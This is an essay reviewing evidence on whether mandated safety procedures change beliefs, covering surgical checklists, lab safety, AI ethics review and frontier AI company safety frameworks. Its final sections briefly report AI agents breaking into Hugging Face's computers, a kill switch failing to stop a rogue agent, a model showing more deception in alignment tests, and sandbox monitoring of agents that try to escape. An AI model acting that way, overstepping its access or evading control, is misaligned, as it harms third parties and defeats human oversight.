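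*Changes in safety climate and teamwork in the operating room* (Erestam, Haglind and colleagues, 2017) describes an attempt to improve the checklist at the Gothenburg hospital, which had used it every day since 2009. The researchers asked groups of staff what to change, then added a fuller description of the patient and the operation and had an assistant tick off every item on paper.

| Change in average score, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Plymouth | Gothenburg |
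|---|---|---|
| Teamwork climate | +12.8 | +0.3 |
| Safety climate | +10.1 | +1.8 |
| Job satisfaction | +15.5 | −2.2 |
| Opinion of management | +13.8 | −5.4 |
| Working conditions | +20.5 | −1.2 |
| Recognising the effects of stress | −9.2 | +1.9 |

The compulsory checklist may not explain the improvement in the Plymouth figures. The largest gain was in working conditions, which a checklist has little power to improve. Something else may have lifted morale in those theatres that year, or the people who answered the second survey may have been happier to begin with. Hill and colleagues could not match individuals between the surveys and had no comparison group. About 60 people answered the first survey and 53 the second, so a few arrivals and departures could have visibly changed the results.

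Before the new procedure, Plymouth staff already rated the importance of briefings at 4.53 out of 5, but they rated the statement that briefings were common in their theatre at only 2.22. A year later the scores were 4.87 and 4.55. The procedure mainly got staff to do what most of them already thought worthwhile, and their opinion of briefings had little room to rise.

The Gothenburg study makes smaller claims but is better designed in one respect. It matched the answers of 72 people who took part in both surveys, so turnover cannot have affected those results. The average teamwork score stayed the same, and the margin of error rules out a gain of much more than three points. The only significant change was a worse opinion of management, which came mostly from the nurses.

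Erestam and colleagues had let staff help design the new version of the checklist, which self-determination theory predicts would make people more willing to accept it. Everyone in the discussion groups welcomed the fuller description of the operation, but in practice the description was often incomplete, and some surgeons seemed reluctant to give it. Staff fully completed only 21% of the 1,267 forms. The anaesthetists had not joined the discussion groups, saying they needed no further education. Nurse assistants were in charge of the checklist but found it hard to get senior colleagues to stop and listen.

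Staff had hardly tried the full procedure, so the unchanged scores are limited evidence about its effect. The study does show that favourable opinions in a discussion group poorly predict what the same people will do in an operating theatre.

### A Tunisian hospital where the practice faded

Two recent papers from Tunisia let us compare attitudes with checklist use over time. Aouicha, Tlili and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Patient Safety Culture Perceptions in Resource‐Limited Operating Rooms*, studied a hospital in Sousse that made the checklist compulsory for every operation in eight theatres. Staff who resisted faced a formal notice that they had to use it. Staff also had help from an introductory session, supervised practice, refresher sessions every two weeks, nurses who coached their colleagues, and visits from the lead researcher three times a week.

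The intensive phase lasted 15 months, until April 2021. Afterwards, the share of favourable answers had risen from 27% to 46% for open communication and from 48% to 59% for teamwork within units. The improvements were still there four months later. The researchers surveyed a second hospital as a control, but they chose the first hospital partly because it was ready to take part, so the two may have differed in their willingness to change.

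*Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation in a Tunisian University Hospital* (Aouicha, Tlili and colleagues, 2026) examined patients' records in four specialties for what appears to be the same programme. A checklist was on file for 42.5% of operations during the 15 months. Use peaked at 60% in the eighth month, soon after an audit at which staff received feedback, and averaged 29.4% in the four months after the programme ended. Many forms were incomplete, so about a quarter of operations over the whole period had a full checklist on file.

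Climate scores therefore held up while use of the checklist, which was supposed to have raised them, fell. The most likely reason is that the scores reflected the training and attention more than the checklist itself, which staff used in fewer than half of operations over the 15 months. Kelman would also expect use to drop after the visits stopped if staff had been complying because someone was watching.

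Interviews with 13 nurses complicate this reading. The nurses described colleagues moving from scepticism to acceptance, and blamed poor use on time pressure and a lack of accountability. Staff used the checklist in about 10% of emergency operations and 9% of night-shift operations, compared with nearly half of planned operations and nearly half of day-shift operations. A nurse may believe in the checklist and still skip it at night or in an emergency. But the researchers interviewed no surgeons, and they recruited the nurses with the help of theatre managers, who may have suggested the more cooperative ones.

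Use also differed by department. Neurosurgery, which had volunteered to try the checklist first, used it in 58% of operations, compared with 23% in orthopaedics. The neurosurgeons were willing to use the checklist before it was required, but they had also started practising with it earlier.

Outside pressure can achieve higher rates than this, at least while it lasts. *Attitudes and compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist*, a Chinese study, found wide acceptance of the checklist among 846 staff from 138 hospitals. Observers who watched 860 operations at five hospitals measured overall compliance of about 80%. Compliance was close to 100% at one of the five, where a team of inspectors went from theatre to theatre and could impose sanctions.

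## University laboratories and compulsory ethics review of AI research

Few outsiders know enough about a laboratory's research to judge whether a scientist is doing it safely, whereas an inspector in an operating theatre can see whether the team pauses before the first incision. Senior academics also choose their own projects and usually have more standing in the university than the administrators who enforce safety rules. In these respects, they are more like research staff at AI companies than like reactor operators.

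Universities require laboratory scientists to follow safety rules. Since 2020, some conferences and funders have also required AI researchers to write about the harm their work could do. Outsiders can't easily check how seriously academics take either requirement.

### Whose job laboratory safety became

In a six-year ethnographic study, Ruthanne Huising and Susan Silbey observed people at work in a university that had to build a system for managing environmental, health and safety risks, similar in principle to Boeing's safety management system. *Governing the gap* (Huising and Silbey, 2011) explains that such a system makes the organisation responsible for setting and carrying out its own rules, which should bring daily practice closer to the written rules. At this university the gap between them kept reopening, because no written system could foresee everything that came up in the work.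 Front-line managers, who were committed to the system, had to keep practice close to the rules.

Professors were much harder to involve. In *Constructing consequences for non compliance in academic laboratories*, Huising and Silbey (2013) describe a faculty that habitually ignored administrative and legal procedures. Safety managers struggled to set up a system for correcting violations. Professors remained shielded from the consequences because they had high status, outsiders couldn't follow their work, and university policy was only loosely connected to laboratory practice.

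If a safety manager takes care of the required steps, behaviour-first change has little chance of reaching the professor, who never carries them out.

### Rules that scientists adopted as their own

*Co-Opting Regulation* (Evans and Silbey, 2021) draws on 17 months of observation of scientists in one bioscience laboratory. Official regulations aimed to protect people's bodies and the environment. The scientists recognised those risks, but they also worried about spoiled experiments and losing their colleagues' trust.

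These worries largely determined which rules scientists followed. If a regulation also protected experiments and trust, they followed it consistently and demanded that others do the same. If it protected only physical safety and the environment, they used their own judgement about following it. When no regulation covered a threat to their experiments or working relationships, they made their own rules, which carried about as much authority in the laboratory as the legal ones.

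Suppose a bottle of a toxic chemical leaks. It could burn someone, pollute the drains, ruin a neighbour's experiment and make colleagues wary of sharing a bench. Scientists like these would probably insist on a rule about sealing bottles, but they might decide case by case whether to follow a rule about goggles, because goggles protect only the wearer's eyes.

Kelman would call the scientists' strict adherence to some rules internalisation, but they seem to have held the relevant values already, so their beliefs appear to have come before their compliance. Evans and Silbey conclude that scientists used the regulations to maintain, and sometimes extend, control over their own work, which is quite different from a regulator changing how scientists view risk.

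In *Why do laws need to be practical?*, Silbey describes biologists and chemists responding in distinctive ways to the regulation and surveillance of their laboratories, and argues that a pragmatic style of regulation reproduces such cultural differences. If complying had changed what scientists believed, the two disciplines might have become more alike.

Unlike researchers who rely on questionnaires, ethnographers can watch how people apply a rule when no inspector is present. But Evans and Silbey observed a laboratory that was already regulated, so they could not compare the scientists' views before and after regulation. The scientists may have complied selectively because they knew that a rule suited some experiments and not others, rather than because they were careless. To get them to wear goggles every time, a university might do better to show them eye injuries from similar laboratories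 than to remind them of the regulation again.

### The NeurIPS impact statements

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society, positive and negative. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that it did not apply. The organisers said they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement.

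Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. Companies were well represented, since 39% of the papers had at least one author in industry. The average statement was 169 words long, or about seven sentences, and about 10% of papers opted out. Effort varied greatly by subject:

| Main subject of paper | Opted out | Average length in words |
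|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimisation | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |

These differences probably reflect the type of research more than the researchers' attitudes. Someone who proves a theorem about convergence has less to say about its effect on society than someone who builds a medical tool, and three-quarters of the theory papers included a statement even though their authors could easily have avoided writing one. Length is also a poor measure of attitude because it may depend on how easily the authors write in English, which was required. Statements averaged 182 words when all of a paper's authors worked in the United States and 135 when they all worked in China.

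The longest statement, at 4,337 words, accompanied the paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Its authors included people who mainly analysed misuse, fairness and other ethical questions. Because OpenAI had already assigned staff to these questions, it had far more to report than a team that started thinking about them just before the deadline.

Authors tended to write more about benefits than harms. Ashurst and colleagues counted an average of 4.6 words meaning "positive" per statement and 3.6 meaning "negative". The true imbalance may be larger, because word counts miss implied benefits, such as when a sentence describes using a method in hospitals. Habits formed in applying for funding could explain part of the imbalance. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that research funders also ask applicants about impact, but usually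 in terms of public benefit, which gives applicants little reason to mention harm.

### What authors thought of the exercise

*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) reports a survey of 50 researchers, about three-quarters of whom had submitted a paper to the conference that year. Most of those who submitted had spent less than two hours on the statement, and only about one in six had looked for help beyond their co-authors. More than 75% believed the statements had played no part in the decision on their paper.

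Respondents were divided over the requirement. While 56% thought "broader impact" was the wrong way to frame it, 44% thought it was right. One supporter said that the requirement "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research." Another respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Some felt unqualified to predict the social effects of their work, which doesn't mean they thought those effects were unimportant.

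The survey can't show whether writing a statement changed anyone's mind, because Abuhamad and Rheault asked for opinions only afterwards. It was also small, and they recruited respondents through social media, email lists and chat groups, which probably attracted people with strong views.

The exercise is more like the experiment in which students wrote essays about tuition fees than like a surgical checklist, because researchers had to come up with the arguments themselves. If people persuade themselves by coming up with arguments, a researcher who spends an hour writing about possible harms might take those harms more seriously, while one who spends it mostly on benefits could become more confident about work they already liked.

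### From a statement to a checklist

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section after one year. The 2021 programme chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it. Ashurst and colleagues suspect that hostility to the statements, some of it visible on social media, also contributed.

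The new checklist asked whether authors had described their work's limitations, supplied their code and discussed potential negative effects on society. Authors could answer "yes", "no" or "n/a", and the chairs said a "no" was sometimes acceptable and not a reason to reject a paper. Any discussion of harm now had to fit within the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine, but authors could use the extra page for anything.

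Researchers can more easily complete the checklist honestly if they do not do what it recommends. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, answers "No" to the question about positive and negative impacts. A short note explains that the introduction mentions a benefit and that the paper does not address any negative effects. That may be reasonable for a paper on statistical testing. The answer is also more candid than a paragraph of invented concerns, and the note tells readers what the paper omits.

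Other fields have kept compulsory ethics sections. Researchers interviewed for *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), which covers security and privacy conferences, had mixed feelings about them. Their best argument for requiring them was that the worst ethical problems arise in papers whose authors don't realise that ethics applies to their work, and those authors would skip a voluntary section. But some researchers were unsure what to write, which may have led to vague sections.

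An interviewee in *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (2025) said that ethics sections could be "performative", but also defended short ones. Somebody who measures traffic between a few computers in their own rack has little to discuss. A short section, like an incomplete surgical checklist, could reflect either indifference or good judgement.

According to *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025), requirements like these have raised awareness, although researchers often treat them as a formality. This reading is fair, but it is based partly on the 2020 statements and Abuhamad and Rheault's survey, so it adds little independent evidence that anyone's beliefs changed.

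### What authors did after reviewers objected

A conference can also ask reviewers to look for ethical problems. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), reviewers can tick a box to flag a paper for ethics review. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) examined what authors did about such flags once reviewers no longer had any power over them.

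The researchers found 2,498 flagged submissions from 2022 to 2026, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. They traced 446 of these to a later public version and compared the two versions.

| Change related to the ethical concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly how the paper discussed it | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

In some of the 76 papers with real changes, authors removed information that identified people, obtained consent or added safety tests. In the papers outside this group, authors left the research as it was.

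Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 papers to find out why. As Kelman's account of compliance predicts, authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version.

Some authors may have thought the reviewer was wrong. In most of the 25 cases, only one of three to five reviewers had raised the concern. In six cases, the authors had been following the relevant practice before the paper was flagged. Authors had also usually finished collecting data and running experiments, so changing the research would have meant redoing parts of it. Nishi and colleagues did not measure how often authors act on technical criticism after a rejection. If authors ignore most of that too, the 17% may reflect how they treat reviewers in general and have little to do with ethics.

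The count also leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. Nishi and colleagues invited 25 researchers to an interview, but only three agreed, and nobody had asked them about their beliefs before the review. One called several of the reviewers' concerns "fair points" but described the main criticism as a matter of presentation, and another compared peer review to a coin flip.

Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors disclose previous ethics flags when they resubmit a paper, which would keep pressure on those who are only complying. They also want conferences to review ethics earlier, before researchers have made the choices under review.

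### Stanford's review before funding

Since 2020, Stanford University has tried early review by requiring researchers who apply for money from its institute for AI research to submit a statement to the Ethics and Society Review. Ethics boards at Stanford and many other American universities protect the people who take part in experiments, but they do not consider how a finished technology might affect everyone else.

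In their statement, researchers describe the risks to society, particular groups and the wider world, and explain what they will do about them. The institute first selects projects on scientific merit. At least two academics, from fields as varied as philosophy and medicine, then comment on each statement, and the panel can ask for changes. The institute makes the final decision but releases the money only after the review is complete.

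One large project proposed AI tutors for schools. The panel worried that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged would learn to focus on those who were easiest to engage and neglect those likely to drop out. It also asked how the researchers would avoid replacing teachers. The researchers promised to consult experts in educational equity and to design the system assuming a teacher would be in the room.

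Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, report that the panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large projects and 35 for smaller ones. It asked all six large projects and ten of the smaller ones for a further response, and eventually supported every proposal.

Researchers from 23 of the 35 smaller projects answered a survey. Of these, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their research, and all were willing to go through it again. Stanford University gives a margin of error of 37% to 77% for the 58% figure, which is consistent with 15 people out of 26. According to Stanford University's *Q&A*, Bernstein had expected complaints about red tape and was surprised by the result.

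Willingness to continue was unanimous, but 37% of the researchers whose projects passed without a further exchange would submit to the review again only if they had to. Those who had a further exchange with the panel would all do so voluntarily. This could be behaviour-first change, but the group is tiny, because the panel had asked only ten of the smaller projects for a response. These researchers had also received more help with their proposals, and all of them said that the review made public criticism of their project less likely, so they may have welcomed the protection from bad publicity without caring more about the harm.

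In interviews with 16 researchers, eight said that the review had raised issues they had not considered. Of the same 16, four could name something specific they had changed, including one whose team was thinking of rebuilding its whole project around privacy. Six were at an early stage and expected the review to shape their later work. Five saw no effect, and one had already collected the data that the panel asked about.

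Their motives were mixed. A researcher in medicine said that they had become interested in research ethics through the review. An engineer recalled the team's reasoning before it spent two hours thinking up ways to misuse its own technology: "We don't want to be embarrassed by not having thought about obvious downstream harms." Acting to avoid disapproval is compliance in Kelman's sense, but it led the team to do the exercise properly, and that kind of experience might lead to belief. Another engineer found the last round of questions "a little bit like busy work" and regretted that it made thinking about ethics feel that way.

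Bernstein and colleagues state that they could not determine what participants had thought before the review, because they conducted both the survey and the interviews afterwards. Some people had applied to the programme because it included an ethics review, so they were probably already sympathetic to it. The survey went only to researchers whose projects the institute wanted to fund, and none of them lost funding because of the panel. The interviewers had each person's survey answers in front of them and asked about them one by one, and researchers who hoped to apply again had some reason to speak well of the review.

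The interviews provide limited evidence of what participants thought before the review. Nearly all the interviewees were new to structured ethics review, and when asked what research ethics meant in their work, only three mentioned issues beyond those an ordinary university ethics board would cover. In 26 of the 35 smaller projects, the panel then raised risks that the researchers had not mentioned. Many participants therefore probably learned something, but learning that a risk exists is only part of coming to believe that one should act on it.

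By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals and involved more than 250 researchers. That month, academics and staff who run the review told the US National Science Foundation in a letter that the process encourages an ethical mindset and may have a lasting effect on how teams approach research. The letter (Stanford HAI, 2024), available from the institute that provides the grants, includes examples but no measurements of attitudes, and Stanford does not appear to have published any since.

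Staff already record which risks researchers name in each statement and which ones the panel adds, which provides some of the data needed to test whether the review has a lasting effect. If it does, the panel should have fewer risks to add for people applying for a second or third time than for newcomers with similar projects. That result would show only that repeat applicants had learned what the panel looks for. Their grant applications to funders that don't ask about harm would be better evidence of what they believe, because any discussion of harm there would be voluntary.

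## Frontier AI companies

Like senior academics, the researchers who build frontier models, the most capable AI models, do work that few outsiders can follow. Since 2024 their companies have written safety rules, and the European Union and California have attached legal duties to those rules. In September 2026 six companies made further promises at the White House. Much less evidence exists about what these staff believe than about what nurses or pilots believe, and most of it comes from people who have resigned.

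### Laws and promises

After an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published safety frameworks. A typical framework describes how the company looks for catastrophic risks, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. It also describes what would trigger stronger safeguards and when the company would pause development. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 now rely on these documents, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

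| Source of the rule | What it asks of a company | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own safety framework | Whatever the company has promised | Voluntary in origin |
| EU AI Act | Meet duties on general-purpose models that pose large-scale risks | Law |
| EU code of practice | Give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria | Voluntary, but signing is a way to show compliance with the Act |
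| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework, which must also cover models used only inside the company | Law, with fines of up to $1 million for each breach of the company's own framework |
| White House accord | Monitor models, set up an internal team, hire an outside auditor and involve the board | Voluntary |

Whether a rule comes from law or from a company's own promise matters more to the company than to its engineers. The company can discipline an engineer for ignoring a rule it adopted voluntarily, so all five can lead to procedures that engineers must follow.

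The safety chapter of the EU code comes closest to regulating attitudes. Under Measure 8.3, signatories agree to promote a "healthy risk culture". One listed sign of such a culture is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and are familiar with the company's framework. These questions cover climate and knowledge, so a company could do well on them even if its staff thought the framework pointless.

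SB 53 relies on companies to set their own standard. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a breach of a framework. A company can also reduce its risk of a fine by promising less or by wording its promises more vaguely.

Senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord. It is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, although President Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories say they consider the controls critical "regardless of whether this is required of companies", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Kelman would expect such a statement from people who had internalised a rule, but only six executives signed it,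 and their employees will receive the controls as instructions from an employer.

The accord had no dates at first, but the companies agreed on some in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company is due to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is due to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord also sets no common testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so one company's audit may be hard to compare with another's.

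### From the accord to an engineer's day

In the accord, the companies promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Each company decides how to do this, and the January standards should turn the promise into instructions for staff.

Suppose one company's standard covers tests of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own by running commands on a computer. An agent under test has to stay in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, while a program monitors it. Before testing a new version of a coding agent, an engineer must confirm that the sandbox has no open route to the internet, turn on the monitor, and name a colleague who will respond to its alerts. If the agent tries to get out, the engineer has to stop the test and write a report before starting another. Later, the internal safety team checks a few of that week's tests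 to confirm that the monitor was on. The external auditor examines the team's work, and the board committee receives reports from both.

This routine would be much like the surgical pause. It takes a few minutes and usually turns up nothing, and someone in a hurry can approve last week's settings without reading them. An engineer might come to value the check after finding an open connection, or come to see it as paperwork if they never find anything.

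But the company could also write software that prevents a test from starting unless the monitor is on. That would probably be safer, just as Boeing made its factory safer by limiting who can start a removal record. The engineer would then no longer have to do anything, so there would be no new behaviour to change what they believe about safety.

The accord gives many of the new duties to specialists. If an internal team does the checking for everyone, the people who train the models may be as little involved as the professors whose safety managers handled the rules for them.

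### How outsiders rate the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, scored highest at 34%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The table compares the median company with a hypothetical company that adopted the best commitment any company made on each criterion.

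| | Median company | Best commitments combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance of risk | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risk | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The second column suggests that the standard was not impossibly high, at least for governance. Governance includes risk culture, audits, the board's role, and who can challenge a decision. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the gap is widest in governance because companies can borrow practices from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risks are still being developed. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a post resembling an executive risk officer. The accord's internal teams and auditors could fill some of these gaps at the companies that signed it.

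The scores are weak evidence of what staff believe, because Stelling and colleagues graded documents. They acknowledge that written commitments may not reflect what a company does. Millstone had a programme for employees' concerns on paper for years while employees dismissed it as a gimmick. A small company with careful staff may also score poorly because it has written little down.

The wording of the frameworks may affect whether staff take them seriously. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it is unclear who makes the final decision. With such wording, an engineer who thinks a launch should stop would have little to hold a manager to.

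Some companies have also weakened their commitments when revising their frameworks. A company may have done this as a sensible adjustment, which Kelman would expect from people who agree with a rule's purpose, or because it wanted to launch sooner. Stelling and colleagues note that outsiders can't easily tell which, because companies don't always record and justify the changes.

### What staff have said

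Unlike the reluctant surgeon in the London pilot, who thought the checklist was unnecessary, many of the AI staff who have spoken publicly think the danger is very serious and their employers' precautions are far too weak.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes many former colleagues as "terrified by the risks" of the systems they are building. Evan Hubinger, Benton's former manager, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10%. According to Benton, many safety researchers feel that their companies are trapped in a race, where stopping would let less conscientious people take their place and carrying on may mean taking part in enormous harm.

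Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told *Time* that colleagues had accepted the AI race as inevitable. He said many therefore concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible, even if they thought "the whole thing" might get out of control.

Earlier departures followed a similar pattern. Jan Leike, who jointly led an OpenAI team working on the safety of future, more powerful systems, resigned in May 2024. Fortune (2024) quotes Leike as saying that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Tech Brew (2026) reports that at least four prominent people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI left within about a week in February 2026. One of them, Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic, wrote of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". But not every resignation concerned the risk of catastrophe. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements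 in ChatGPT.

These accounts suggest that a company can have a poor safety climate even if its staff have strong safety attitudes. Engineers at such a company might not need a rule to persuade them that the technology is dangerous, but they may doubt that managers would delay a launch because of the danger.

However, resignation letters are a poor substitute for a survey. Most of these writers worked on safety, so they had probably thought about the dangers more than the engineers who train the models or the managers who sell them. An engineer who considers the warnings exaggerated has little reason to resign and publish an essay about it. Benton knew many safety researchers personally, so the description of their fears is credible, but it does not show how common those fears are across a whole company.

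Staff who remain have reasons to keep quiet, including money. The interviewer in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* notes that Anthropic made many of its employees millionaires, and some billionaires, when it went public. In Festinger's theory, a large reward gives people less need to change their minds, and believing that somebody worse would otherwise do the job would have the same effect. This might explain how people can fear a technology and keep building it. But the large replication found little support for that part of the theory, and some staff may have concluded, without any self-deception, that they do more good inside the company.

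### David Robinson's case against OpenAI

In three and a half years at OpenAI, David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company judges whether a model is too risky to release. He resigned in the autumn of 2026 and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

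Robinson mainly criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, finds out what goes wrong and strengthens the safeguards. In an NPR interview, transcribed in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said that this worked well for chatbots. Agents can act in the world, so a mistake that would once have produced a bad answer can now lead to an agent breaking into another company's computers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson also cited a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent.

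He attributes the method to the culture of the people who use it. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him describing a culture that begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He thinks the situation calls for humility, which does not come naturally to people who have succeeded through extreme confidence. But *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices".

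According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, Robinson sees the problem as one of culture as well as rules and legislation, and thinks stronger incentives for safety have to come from outside the companies. He wants AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with slower planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He told NPR that government could "make that an expectation". He also wants companies to use safety experts from other fields and, before they build much more capable models, to develop a science of making models behave safely when nobody is watching.

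Blaming culture is consistent with asking for outside pressure if behaviour can change before culture does, as James Reason thought. At Millstone, the regulator's order forced managers to act before their staff trusted them. Robinson's proposal would fail if outside incentives led companies only to produce better paperwork.

Robinson's experience counts against the idea that carrying out a procedure makes people believe in it. He helped write the rules and oversaw a dozen rounds of the work, and he came to think them inadequate. Mike Brothers at Millstone also changed his mind after running a required programme, although he moved from complacency to concern about retaliation. In both cases, the work showed the person evidence of how their organisation behaved. Robinson's opinion of safety itself doesn't seem to have fallen, so his case is not a boomerang effect.

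OpenAI did not accept his conclusion. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. He added that OpenAI was strengthening security where it trains and tests models, working more with outside evaluators, and improving its live monitoring.

Some recent evidence supported the company. On 28 September it cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, reportedly said that the model had done badly on tests of alignment, meaning whether it acts as people intend, and had shown more deception. Cancelling a launch is expensive, so it is better evidence than a statement. It does not show the company's reason, though, because managers who feared another public failure two months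 after the Hugging Face attack might have cancelled the release even if they did not believe in the tests. OpenAI released a different model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the day after the cancellation.

Robinson wrote only days after leaving, and he admitted hiring a public relations firm, though he said he alone decided to speak out. Neither fact makes his account wrong. The bigger limitation is that one senior employee can describe how the company makes decisions but can't show how many of his colleagues share the optimism he criticises.

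Soon after the cancelled launch, OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. OpenAI's staff might suspect retaliation, as Millstone's staff did when managers there disciplined a critic. Even if that suspicion was wrong, it could make OpenAI's staff less willing to speak up.

### Bengio's call to leave

Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible, published an open letter to researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), five days after Robinson's essay. He argues that the companies' safety work is not doing enough to slow a dangerous race and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of releasing the next model. He concedes that staff have real reasons to stay, including access to far more information and resources than the public has.

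Bengio also describes in the letter how work can distort belief. For years he played down colleagues' warnings, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could continue work he loved. The release of ChatGPT made the "cognitive dissonance" too great, and he moved his research to AI safety. His years of playing down the warnings resemble the process Festinger described, except that they made him feel safer about risky work. If he is right about himself, then when an engineer spends ten minutes a day on a safety check and the rest of the day making models more powerful, the work on models may influence the engineer's beliefs more than the check does.

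In the later change, Bengio saw what ChatGPT could do, revised his opinion of the danger and then changed his work, without any regulator ordering him to. However, he is recalling his own motives years afterwards, and people often simplify such stories. He also has an interest in persuading researchers to move, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safer AI and needs staff.

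If researchers follow his advice, their departure will change the average attitude at their old companies even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose the 100 people at a company rate the statement "Safety checks are worth delaying a launch" from 1 to 5. Twenty safety-minded staff answer 5 and the other 80 answer 3, so the average is 3.4. If ten of the 20 resign and the company replaces them with people who answer 3, the average drops to 3.2.

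Now suppose a new procedure also convinces 20 of the remaining staff, who move from 3 to 4. The average returns to 3.4. A researcher comparing the two averages would conclude that the procedure had no effect, even though it had persuaded a fifth of the workforce.

Resignations in protest could raise a company's safety climate scores while leaving it with staff who care less about safety on average. People who resign in protest probably rate their managers' commitment to safety lower than their colleagues do, so the average rating would rise once they leave. An outside auditor who relied on climate scores might therefore record an improvement after the company lost its most safety-minded people.

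Such losses can be concentrated in one group, as they were at OpenAI. According to Fortune (2024), former employee Daniel Kokotajlo believed that resignations had decimated the company's researchers working on the safety of future, more powerful systems. The article names eight who had left, including co-founder John Schulman, in addition to Leike and the other leader of his team. Ten departures would hardly change the average view among staff at a large company, but they could matter a great deal if those ten people were the ones who questioned launch decisions.

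Resignations can also change minds directly. Someone who stays may take the warnings more seriously after a respected colleague gives up a well-paid job over them, or may feel accused and become defensive. Some people who leave keep up pressure from outside. Benton, for example, left to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. Robinson apparently thought he should have stayed to fight for a different approach, but found this nearly impossible because everything moved so fast.

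### The survey that would help

No AI company appears to have published a survey that asked the same staff about safety before and after a new requirement, such as the frameworks, SB 53 or the EU code. There is not even a public equivalent of Boeing's repeated surveys on interference.

A company could also survey its technical staff about safety before the accord's minimum standards take effect at the end of January 2027, then again six and twelve months later. Staff have known about the accord since September, so the first survey could miss early changes in their beliefs, but it would still come before most of them had to do anything new.

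Each person would need a private code, like the ones pilots used for the attitude questionnaire. The questions should separate three beliefs that company surveys often mix together: whether staff think a catastrophe is likely, whether they think a particular check helps to prevent one, and whether they think managers would delay a launch because of that check. Staff like those Benton describes might answer yes to the first and no to the other two.

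Behaviour would be easier to measure at an AI company than in a hospital. Researchers could use computer logs to check whether the monitor was running, how long an engineer spent reading an alert, and whether anyone tried to switch it off. The company could also count how often staff raised concerns without being required to. The researchers should also contact people who leave, because they may have changed their minds about safety, or may have left because their colleagues hadn't changed theirs.

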